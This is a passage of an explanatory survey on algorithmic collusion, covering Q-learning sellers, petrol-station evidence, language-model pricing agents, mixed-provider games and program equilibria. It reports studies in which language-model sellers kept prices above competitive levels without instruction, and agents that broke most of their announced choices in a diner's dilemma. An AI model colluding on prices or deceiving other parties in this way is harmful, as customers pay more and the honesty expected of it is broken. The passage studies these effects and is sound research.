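Matching sellers from different runs cut the index by 80 per cent, and the fall was just as large when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each seller had learned how to get back to 1.78 with one particular partner, not just that 1.78 is a good price, and the same responses led to other prices with a new partner.

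Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse in 2020, when they paired pricing algorithms that had trained with different partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a real market, the algorithms would have been setting prices for real customers while they relearned to coordinate.

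### What the best deviation earns

The most direct way to test whether punishment sustains the prices is to compute the best response to each seller. Because the partner's strategy is frozen, this is an ordinary planning problem with 225 states, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it exactly. On average, a seller could have earned 17.5 per cent more by switching to the best response, even after accounting for its partner's reactions. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

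This is consistent with the finding that price cuts are unprofitable, because the seller in that test cuts its price once and then immediately returns to its learned strategy, which takes it through the price war. A seller with a better plan could, for example, undercut its partner again at each step as prices climb back. The learned responses therefore deter the single cut used in the test, but not the deviation that a well-informed rival would choose.

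The audit is harder to reconcile with the 50.5 per cent of runs that Calvano and colleagues classed as on-path equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only one-step improvements, in which the seller deviates once and then returns to its own strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading, but they also say they compared each strategy with the best response to its rival. Running the full calculation on the original tables would settle the matter.

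Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. In the audit, every pair trained for a fixed period and play restarted from a random state every 10,000 steps, unlike in the original experiment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent. That is still substantial, though five pairs is a very small sample.

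The audit's evidence does not fully support its title. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help stabilise prices against simple deviations, and they tested only one discount factor. If punishment played no part, it would be hard to explain why the profit gain fell so far when Calvano and colleagues made the sellers less patient.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the sellers don't learn to undercut, even though it would pay, because of the way random trials fade out. Early in training, each seller visits all the states, but its partner is also choosing at random, so it learns little about how the partner will eventually behave. Later, the sellers keep to a few states around their usual prices, so most of the table still reflects a few early experiences with a partner that has since changed.

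They suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, an idea Drew Fudenberg and David Levine set out in 1993. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy only needs to be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs only need to be right about what the player observes. A player can be quite wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, because it never observes the result.

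Suppose a seller's table lists the value of charging 1.78 as 6.45 and the value of cutting to 1.62 as 6.3. The first estimate is accurate because the seller tests it every period. But if the best plan that begins with a cut would earn 17.5 per cent more than 6.45, or about 7.6, the second estimate is too low. The seller never corrects it because it never makes the cut. Its partner may be making the same mistake, and as long as neither experiments, both keep earning high profits.

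Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer this as an interpretation and do not prove it. A Q-learner also estimates profits rather than forming beliefs about its rival. The idea still explains how high prices can last without being a best response. It also implies that these prices should be fragile, because a few well-chosen experiments by either seller could end them.

### Finer prices

If the high prices depend on the sellers learning a small set of states, a larger table should make those prices harder to reach. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by giving the sellers more prices to choose from over the same range, while keeping training at two million periods. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for each number of prices.

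| Prices to choose from | Entries in each table | Average updates per entry | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The runs also became far more alike. The standard deviation of the index across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200. With 200 prices, someone who had seen one run could have forecast the average price in the next to within a small fraction of one per cent. Adding options therefore made these learners' long-run prices easier to predict.

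The third column of the table suggests that the sellers may resemble one another because they have learned so little. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the entries never change from their starting values. Calvano and colleagues also tried 100 prices, but let the sellers learn until they settled, and the profit gain was still 70 per cent. If both sellers charge the same price, this corresponds to an index of about 0.49, twice the figure in the audit. The audit kept training fixed as the number of prices grew, so it doesn't show that finer prices prevent collusion.

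### Explanations that need no punishment

Some Q-learners have no memory of past prices, so they can't punish anyone, yet they still reach high prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced this to asynchronous updating, in which a Q-learner revises its estimate only for the action it has just taken. A synchronous learner also works out what every other action would have earned and revises all its estimates at once.

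Suppose two learners without memory are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each values cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, the latter estimate being left over from a time when both were defecting. Defecting now would earn 5. A synchronous learner updates its estimate for defection every round, even while cooperating. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 1.4, then 1.76, and after seven rounds it passes 3 and the learner defects. An asynchronous learner updates that estimate only when it defects, so it must try defection seven times. If it defects at random in one round out of 200, this takes about 1,400 rounds, and the pair mostly cooperates in the meantime.

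Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted learners updated synchronously. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza later proved a similar result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also explained how asynchronous learners can return to cooperation after it breaks down, through what they call spontaneous coupling. Both players' payoffs depend on the same pair of actions, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. A spell of mutual defection lowers both players' estimates for defecting, and both may then go back to cooperating at about the same time, without either threatening the other.

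*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) provides one test of this idea by simulating sellers that don't always change their prices at the same time. This makes it harder for sellers without memory to move to high prices together, and the paper suggests that adding noise to the timing of price changes could reduce collusion. But sellers that can see and react to a rival's current price are more likely to collude.

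The theory of coupling also allows some forecasts. Banchio and Mantegazza derived a limit on the rate of random trials below which cooperation is possible. Above that limit, the players learn to defect. Conjeaud lets two firms choose this rate for themselves and proves that, in every equilibrium of that choice, both earn more than in the one-round equilibrium. In his simulations, each firm tends to experiment more than is good for their joint profits, because extra trials help it exploit a rival that learns more slowly.

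If the random trials gradually fade away instead, the long-run prediction can be the opposite. Conjeaud describes two results from 2024 in which mutual defection is the only outcome that remains stable in the limit, although simulated Q-learners often behave differently. Theorists can therefore predict the outcome for some designs, but the prediction depends on details of the learning rule that a firm might consider minor.

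Coupling alone doesn't fully explain the sellers' profits in the standard experiment, because sellers without memory made only modest gains. Those with memory could have learned to punish, but the audit suggests that few used it in a way that would deter a clever rival. Having similar learning settings also seems to help sellers keep profits high. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, point out that most experiments give both learners the same learning and exploration rates. When they let the rates differ, it became difficult to reach an outcome in which every seller made supracompetitive profits.

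### Faster learners

Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. If a seller changes its price every hour, a million periods take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, a more modern method that replaces the table with neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price will be, and another, the actor, chooses the price. Each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the sellers learn faster and can choose any price within the range.

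Frick ran 100 simulations of the two-seller market, each for 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. The average was lower than the 40 per cent profit gain that two sellers would have if they chose prices at random.

Frick then froze the sellers and repeated the one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases tested, and in these the other seller cut its own price sharply and then gradually raised it again. In most of the other cases the cut was profitable, but the gain was usually only a few thousandths or hundredths of one per cent.

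The 36 per cent is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it looks. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, cuts were already unprofitable in 41 per cent of cases. The graphs of the price war and recovery also include only runs in which the cut was unprofitable, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Frick did not compute the best response over many periods, the test that the Q-learners failed, but did check cuts that lasted five periods. Of the cuts that were unprofitable over one period, 83 per cent were also unprofitable over five.

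A phase diagram for one of Frick's pairs gives better evidence of a real scheme. The pair has two attractors, one at high prices and one near the competitive level. Prices return to the high level after a small deviation, but after a large one both sellers move to the low level and stay there. The response depends on what the deviating seller did, unlike in the 914 Q-learning pairs that always ended up at the same prices. Other runs had one or two attractors, but Frick doesn't report how many had each.

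### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't show whether pricing software raises prices in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using data from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their prices, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they didn't have a list of the stations that used the software.

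Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, explain how they dealt with this in a shorter article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to the local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the middle of 2017.

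Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its profits are about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for the head office's decision to support it. That decision affects whether a station adopts but, they assume, is otherwise unrelated to conditions at that station.

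By this method, adopting the software raised margins by about 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had only helped stations to predict demand, one would expect stations without competitors to benefit too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Where all the stations had adopted it, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price increase.

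This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show that the programs learned to collude as the simulated sellers did. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and couldn't see which program each station used. If neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices directly. Grondin and colleagues add that firms may introduce a better pricing model at the same time as a learning algorithm, so their effects are hard to separate.

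The timing doesn't fit the standard simulations well either. Frick notes that the German margins rose over a couple of years, far too quickly for table-based Q-learners starting from nothing and changing prices every hour. Firms could train their software before using it, but Q-learners that trained with different partners and then stopped learning lose most of their coordination when they meet. To explain the German result, the software would have to learn much faster than these Q-learners, learn something that still works with a new rival, or come from the same supplier as the rival's software.

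### What nobody foresaw

The theory of repeated games had long allowed for high prices, and in 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, which kept prices up. But no theory predicted the figure of 85 per cent, or even guaranteed that the sellers would settle. Simulation made the average predictable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, using their own code and a somewhat different training schedule, obtained an average price almost exactly two thirds of the way to the monopoly level. An individual pair is much harder to forecast, since the standard deviation across pairs was 0.18.

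The mechanism has proved harder to predict than the price level, and it is hard to identify even afterwards. The designers specified a learning rule, a market and a reward for profit, but not how a seller should respond to a price cut. In a market with six prices, the method produced a clean punishment rule. With 15 prices, the same method produced responses that look like punishment but fail against a well-planned deviation.

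The dependence on a particular partner came from the training history, which the designers didn't control in detail. Calvano and colleagues noticed it only when they separated the pairs. Knowing that two sellers use Q-learning with identical settings and the same usual price isn't enough to tell whether they will keep prices high together. A short calculation from both finished tables can answer that, because a frozen pair has only 225 states to check.

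## Do language-model agents behave like these learners?

A language-model agent has no table of estimates that an analyst could check. Its weights stay the same throughout a game, but its play can change a lot because it receives different text each round.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, built pricing agents that work this way. Before each round, a program sends the model a prompt containing its role and goal, its costs, the plan it wrote last time and the results of up to 100 recent rounds. The results include its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rival's prices. The model replies with a price, its reasons and a new plan. The program then calculates both sellers' sales and adds them to the record for the next prompt. The model retains nothing between rounds, so earlier rounds can affect its price only through the record and the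 plan.

Like a Q-learner, this agent tries prices, sees what they earn and adjusts. A person wrote the formula that updates a Q-learner's table, but the effect of an extra line of text on this agent's next price depends on billions of weights. The agent also settles on prices much faster. Keppo and colleagues count prices as settled once they have all stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 rounds. Two patient agents passed this test after an average of 195 rounds, so their prices had come together after about 95. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners were still choosing two prices in three at random after 100,000 rounds.

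Some of this speed probably comes from prior knowledge, since language models' training data includes textbook accounts of competition and price wars. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose in each round whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. In the basic version, almost all the attacks came in the first round, before the agents had any experience to learn from.

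### High prices without training

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each seller in Calvano and colleagues' market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but they did not see the demand formula and could not send messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes this design and repeats the main experiment with another model.

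Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 rounds per run. Both prompts set the goal of maximising long-run profit, and neither instructed the agents to collude, retaliate or coordinate. The first added a warning against undermining profitability. The second encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive pricing, with a reminder that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Over the last 50 rounds, average prices were above the one-round equilibrium with both prompts. They were much higher with the first, which sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level.

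The agents with the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the reminder did not supply missing knowledge. To test whether the agents' own notes mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with text expressing concern about a price war, and restarted from that point. The agent then charged significantly more. Its notes therefore help determine its behaviour, as the entries in a Q-learner's table do.

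The agents also tended to follow each other's prices up and down, as they would under a scheme of rewards and punishments. But the Q-learner results showed that such reactions don't prove that undercutting is unprofitable. The direct test is to compute the best deviation, which is infeasible for an agent that reads 100 rounds of prices because there are far too many possible histories.

Garra ran the two prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, again 21 times each. Prices ended above the equilibrium in 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt and 29 per cent with the second. The effect was in the same direction as with GPT-4, but price levels differed. With the second prompt, average prices were above the equilibrium for GPT-4 and below it for DeepSeek. Only the second prompt mentioned the benefit of undercutting, so the wording wasn't economically neutral. Still, a firm could easily write either prompt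 without thinking about collusion.

Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the equilibrium. Including expected damages for overcharging in the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to the equilibrium. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the equilibrium for that market.

### Unequal sellers

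In these experiments, both sellers used the same language model and prompt, but competing firms might use different ones. Keppo and colleagues therefore made the sellers differ. To predict the effects, they used a theoretical model in which two sellers keep prices high until one detects the other undercutting, then compete forever.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the reasoning. Let δ be a player's discount factor and ρ the probability that the other player detects a defection. Defecting gains 2 points now and, if detected, costs 2 points in every later round. A player has no reason to defect if:

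δ ≥ 2/(2 + 2ρ)

The threshold is 1/2 if the other player always detects a defection and 2/3 if it does so half the time. If it never does, no amount of patience is enough. Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain if either seller is impatient or can't see the other's prices.

The sellers in the main experiment were copies of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. A patient agent's prompt gave it a discount factor of 0.95, and a short-sighted agent's gave it 0. Keppo and colleagues tested ten conditions, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds in each, or 100 runs in all. These are the seven conditions with two sellers:

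| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, one without rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
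| Patient agent and active Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | Never |

(In the last two rows, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round.)

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices, as the model predicted. The model also implies that one short-sighted seller should end collusion altogether, but prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level. Ordinary price leadership could explain most of this gap. Suppose a patient seller holds its price steady and its rival always picks the most profitable price for the current round. By the formula for sales in this market, the patient seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and its rival then charges about 1.55. Their average is 8 per cent above the competitive price, although neither threatens the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted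 one 1.60.

The model made no prediction about agents of different sizes. When the agents differed in size, prices were almost as high as with two identical agents, but took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger agent kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented. The smaller agent eventually settled at about 1.80 and the larger one at 1.75, prices at which the larger agent earns about 15 per cent more. Keppo and colleagues interpret the two agents as a leader and a follower, and note that in earlier economic theory, differences between firms could help them collude.

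They say the failure with Q-learners happened because the two kinds of algorithm couldn't interpret each other's signals. A simpler explanation may be that a language model is just another unfamiliar partner, since frozen Q-learners lose most of their coordination even with other Q-learners they haven't trained with. The Q-learner that was still learning had at most 1,000 rounds to adjust, far fewer than Q-learners normally need.

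### More sellers

The other three conditions had three, four or five patient agents. Keppo and colleagues compare all the prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes prices 36 per cent too high with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and only 3 per cent with five. However, the competitive price itself falls as sellers join the market. Recalculating it for each number of sellers changes the comparison:

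| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

With five sellers, the agents never passed the test for settling, which is harder to pass when five prices have to stay close together. Their final prices were still at least 15 per cent above the competitive price, and the figure given for five sellers is the lowest of those prices. The fall in price from three sellers to five fits the standard theory that collusion gets harder as competitors are added, but the rise from two to three does not. With three sellers, the agents charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though they might have agreed on it because it is a round number.

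### The same test with another model

Keppo and colleagues repeated four of the conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. Differences in patience and data again lowered prices, but the price levels were very different. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that much, each earns 0.239 per round, hardly more than the 0.223 from competing and far below the 0.337 from charging the monopoly price.

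Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged only 1.05, just above their cost of 1, although either could have earned more in the current round by raising its price. Theory predicted that patience would raise prices, and patient agents charged 2.31. When Keppo and colleagues told the patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their price fell to 1.04. That instruction had a larger effect than either of the differences that Keppo and colleagues' model covered.

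### What the agents can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information agents received and the form of their answers. Their main market is more competitive than Calvano and colleagues' because the products are identical and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. In the one-round equilibrium, prices are close to cost.

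They compared two ways of using the model. In the first, the agent reads a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets a price every round. In the second, the agent reads a summary of its own results and updates its strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds. It gives a probability for each price on a list, and a program draws prices using those probabilities. When two agents of the first kind met, prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15 per cent of the surplus, compared with 95 per cent when both agents were of the second kind. The surplus is the difference between what the products were worth to customers and what they cost to make.

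To separate the causes, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the record roughly halved the collusion index, and the complete second arrangement reduced it to 0.13. The effect of hidden prices matches the theory of detection, but that theory doesn't cover agents that receive a summary instead of the full record.

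The second kind of agent behaved much more like an ordinary learner. Bichler and colleagues described it with a short rule in which the agent keeps much of its previous strategy, favors prices that have recently been profitable, and is cautious about charging more than usual. When they fitted the rule on some runs and tested it on others, its average error in predicting the agent's final price was 0.020, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. The rule doesn't explain the first kind of agent, which sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because its rival might respond. Restricting what the agent could see made its behavior easier to predict.

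This second kind of agent also did well against four standard learning algorithms, with ten runs against each. It earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. Such algorithms needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices when they played each other. The advantage depended on the opponent learning slowly. In a run against an algorithm that used its rival's price to work out what every price would have earned, the first kind of agent got only 29 per cent of the profit.

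Hiding prices did not always restore competition in mixed markets, where the two sellers used the model differently. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices worked out from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It raised its prices after its rival did, usually charging slightly less, and earned 71 per cent of the sellers' combined profit in the last 100 rounds. In another mixed market, one seller's share over the same period was 86 per cent when both sellers used a Gemini model, but only 4 per cent when both used GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on. Because of this variation, and because Bichler and colleagues ran each mixed market only once, these shares are examples rather than estimates.

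### Cooperation outside pricing

Language-model agents can also cooperate in ways that benefit all the players and harm no customers. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities instead of prices. In their two-player example, a player that chooses quantity x when the total is X earns x(15 − X). At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose 5 and each earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.

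The agents started at a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 and later to 3.75, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth round. When Yao and colleagues made one player choose 5.625, the best response to 3.75, the other retaliated by choosing 5, then returned to 3.75 after its opponent made a large concession. In a test of the endgame, an agent began to raise its quantity in round 9 and played its exact best response in the final round. Strict theory predicts that players who know when the game will end won't cooperate at all, because each expects the other to defect in the last round, then in the one before, and so on back to the start.

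The agents' play also depended on their instructions in the work by Yao and colleagues. The agents converged to the Nash equilibrium when told to consider only the current round, but their play became unstable when the prompt didn't specify how far ahead to look. In a second game, two players bid for shares of a resource, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. If both cut their bids by the same factor, they received the same shares for less money. The agents learned to do this in three trials of ten rounds, but their prompt had explained the benefit, recommended low bids and advised punishing anyone who took advantage. The trials therefore show that agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would have found it themselves.

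With more than two players, cooperation depended on seeing each individual's choice. When the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total is all they need to calculate their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues think fairness is central to the agents' reasoning, and an agent that sees only a total can't tell who is doing their share.

More visibility can also undermine cooperation. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small Qwen model see some of one another's past moves. In a game where players paid into a shared pool, the group did best when nobody could see what any other player had paid, because free-riding spread when players could observe one another. In games where the choice that was attractive to the individual was also good for the group, seeing more usually helped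 or made no difference. Ilami and Heydari used only one model, so the difference from Yao and colleagues' result could come from the model, the prompts or the games.

### Partners from different providers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, mixed OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. They were free to act differently from what they had announced. The study covers six games and 126 conditions, with 20 trials of each.

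The clearest differences appeared in the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 points but lowers each other diner's by 1.2. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

| Group | Single agent's average | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | – | 2.99 |
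| Five GPT agents | – | 2.00 |
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

(For the mixed groups with Llama, the single agent announced first.)

Llama's averages in the mixed groups are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive meal while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing everyone else, increased its losses.

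The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the agents saw after each round who had broken their word. Claude and GPT adapted to each other only in what they announced. About nine in ten of their announcements were false in the first round, but by the fourth they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal they had been ordering all along.

How often a model did what it announced was a poor predictor of its payoff. In single-model groups, GPT and Llama both broke more than 96 per cent of their announcements in this game. GPT announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, while Llama usually did the reverse, so the Llama group earned almost the maximum. Payoff gaps were much smaller in four of the other games, at no more than 0.45 points, so mixing providers doesn't always leave one model far behind the others.

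### Direction and level

The attack game gives the best evidence of how far theory can predict these agents. Chupilkin ran it 80 times in each of four versions, with 20 games for each of four models. In the basic version, with two players and no stated end, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. Adding a third player raised this to 81 per cent, and telling the players there would be exactly ten rounds raised it to 100 per cent. Public messages reduced it to 42.5 per cent. Theories of conflict predict all three shifts, and the main effects held within individual models, even though some models attacked far more often than others.

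In the pricing experiments, theory was similarly reliable about the effects of patience and access to rivals' prices, and it correctly predicted that prices would be lower with four or five sellers than with three. It could not predict the price level, which for two patient sellers ranged from 1.04 to 2.31 depending on the model and the instructions. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's payoff depended mainly on its partners. It earned nearly 3 points when playing with copies of itself and nearly zero when playing with Claude agents.

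## Are fixed strategies really easier to predict?

Tit for tat is easy to predict because it is short and remembers only one move. Other fixed strategies can be hard to predict in full, even when they fit in a sentence. For example, a rule could ignore its opponent and cooperate in round n if 2n + 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, and otherwise defect. It cooperates in round 1, because 4 = 2 + 2, and in round 2, because 6 = 3 + 3. Whether it ever defects depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since Christian Goldbach proposed it in 1742. Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10^18, so the rule will cooperate throughout any real match, but nobody knows whether it would always cooperate in an endless one.

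### What no program can decide

Computer scientists call the general difficulty the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No method can do this for every program. The reasoning goes back to Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Suppose someone wrote a perfect predictor. Someone else could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the forecast, looping forever if the forecast is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

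Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost any yes-or-no question about what programs do. If the answer depends on a program's behaviour rather than on how its code is written, and differs between programs, no method answers the question correctly for every program.

The same obstacle exists in the prisoner's dilemma. For any program P, there is a strategy that runs P in the background, one step per round, and cooperates until P stops, then defects from then on. Its next move is always easy to compute. But it eventually defects if and only if P stops, so no general method can determine whether such a strategy will ever defect.

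These theorems don't rule out predicting many fixed strategies in practice. They are about endless play, and for a match of a million rounds one can run the strategy. They also assume unlimited memory, whereas Rubinstein's finite machines must eventually repeat themselves. And a method that fails on some programs may still work on those that people write. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The researchers found the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that involve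 chance.

### Programs that read each other

Prediction is harder when a program can read its opponent's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3 points. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other program would then defect and the player who switched would earn at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between the players, which it is not in the ordinary one-round game.

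Two copies of this program are easy to predict, but an extra space in one would make both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls such equilibria "very brittle". It is also hard to predict which programs people will submit. Tennenholtz proved that an equilibrium exists for every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least 1 point here, so assuming that programmers are rational barely narrows down what they will submit.

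*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines programs that look for proofs about each other instead of comparing texts. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every text of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Yet each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless chain that no proof of limited length could contain. If it were, both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks to predict the outcome, and around 95 per cent expected defection.

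The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It starts from a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Call the sentence Ψ. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. One can check that proof mechanically, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof.
2. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
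3. Both programs find that proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore does have a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The full version also has to keep the proofs within the length limit, which is why k must be large.

CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the program seems more generous than DUPOC. Its behavior also depends on k, the limit on proof length. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD defects when k is a billion but cooperates when k is 10, because no proof that its opponent will defect fits into ten characters.

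Even specialists make mistakes with these programs. In an exercise marked "easy", Critch and colleagues considered a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They wrote that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues refuted that answer using Löb's theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Since the opponent never defects, the statement can be true only if the program doesn't cooperate. The program is in effect searching for a proof that it will defect, and finding one would make it defect. It therefore defects against a harmless opponent through a self-fulfilling prediction, the same way DUPOC comes to cooperate.

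Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, though they guessed the outcome correctly. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for one proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns any proof one agent is looking for into an equally long proof the other is looking for. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. That is impossible, because DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. Both searches must fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

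These cases show that a fixed rule only a few lines long can be very hard to predict, even for the people who wrote it. However, each prediction only has to be worked out once. Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked proofs hold for every future match between the same programs. Some worst-case guarantees are also easy to derive. For example, one line of reasoning is enough to prove that DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, whatever code that opponent runs.

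The outcome also depends on how much each program can observe about the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only pure equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. An analyst who has both programs but doesn't know what each can observe about the other could therefore get the outcome wrong.

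### The book that cost $23 million

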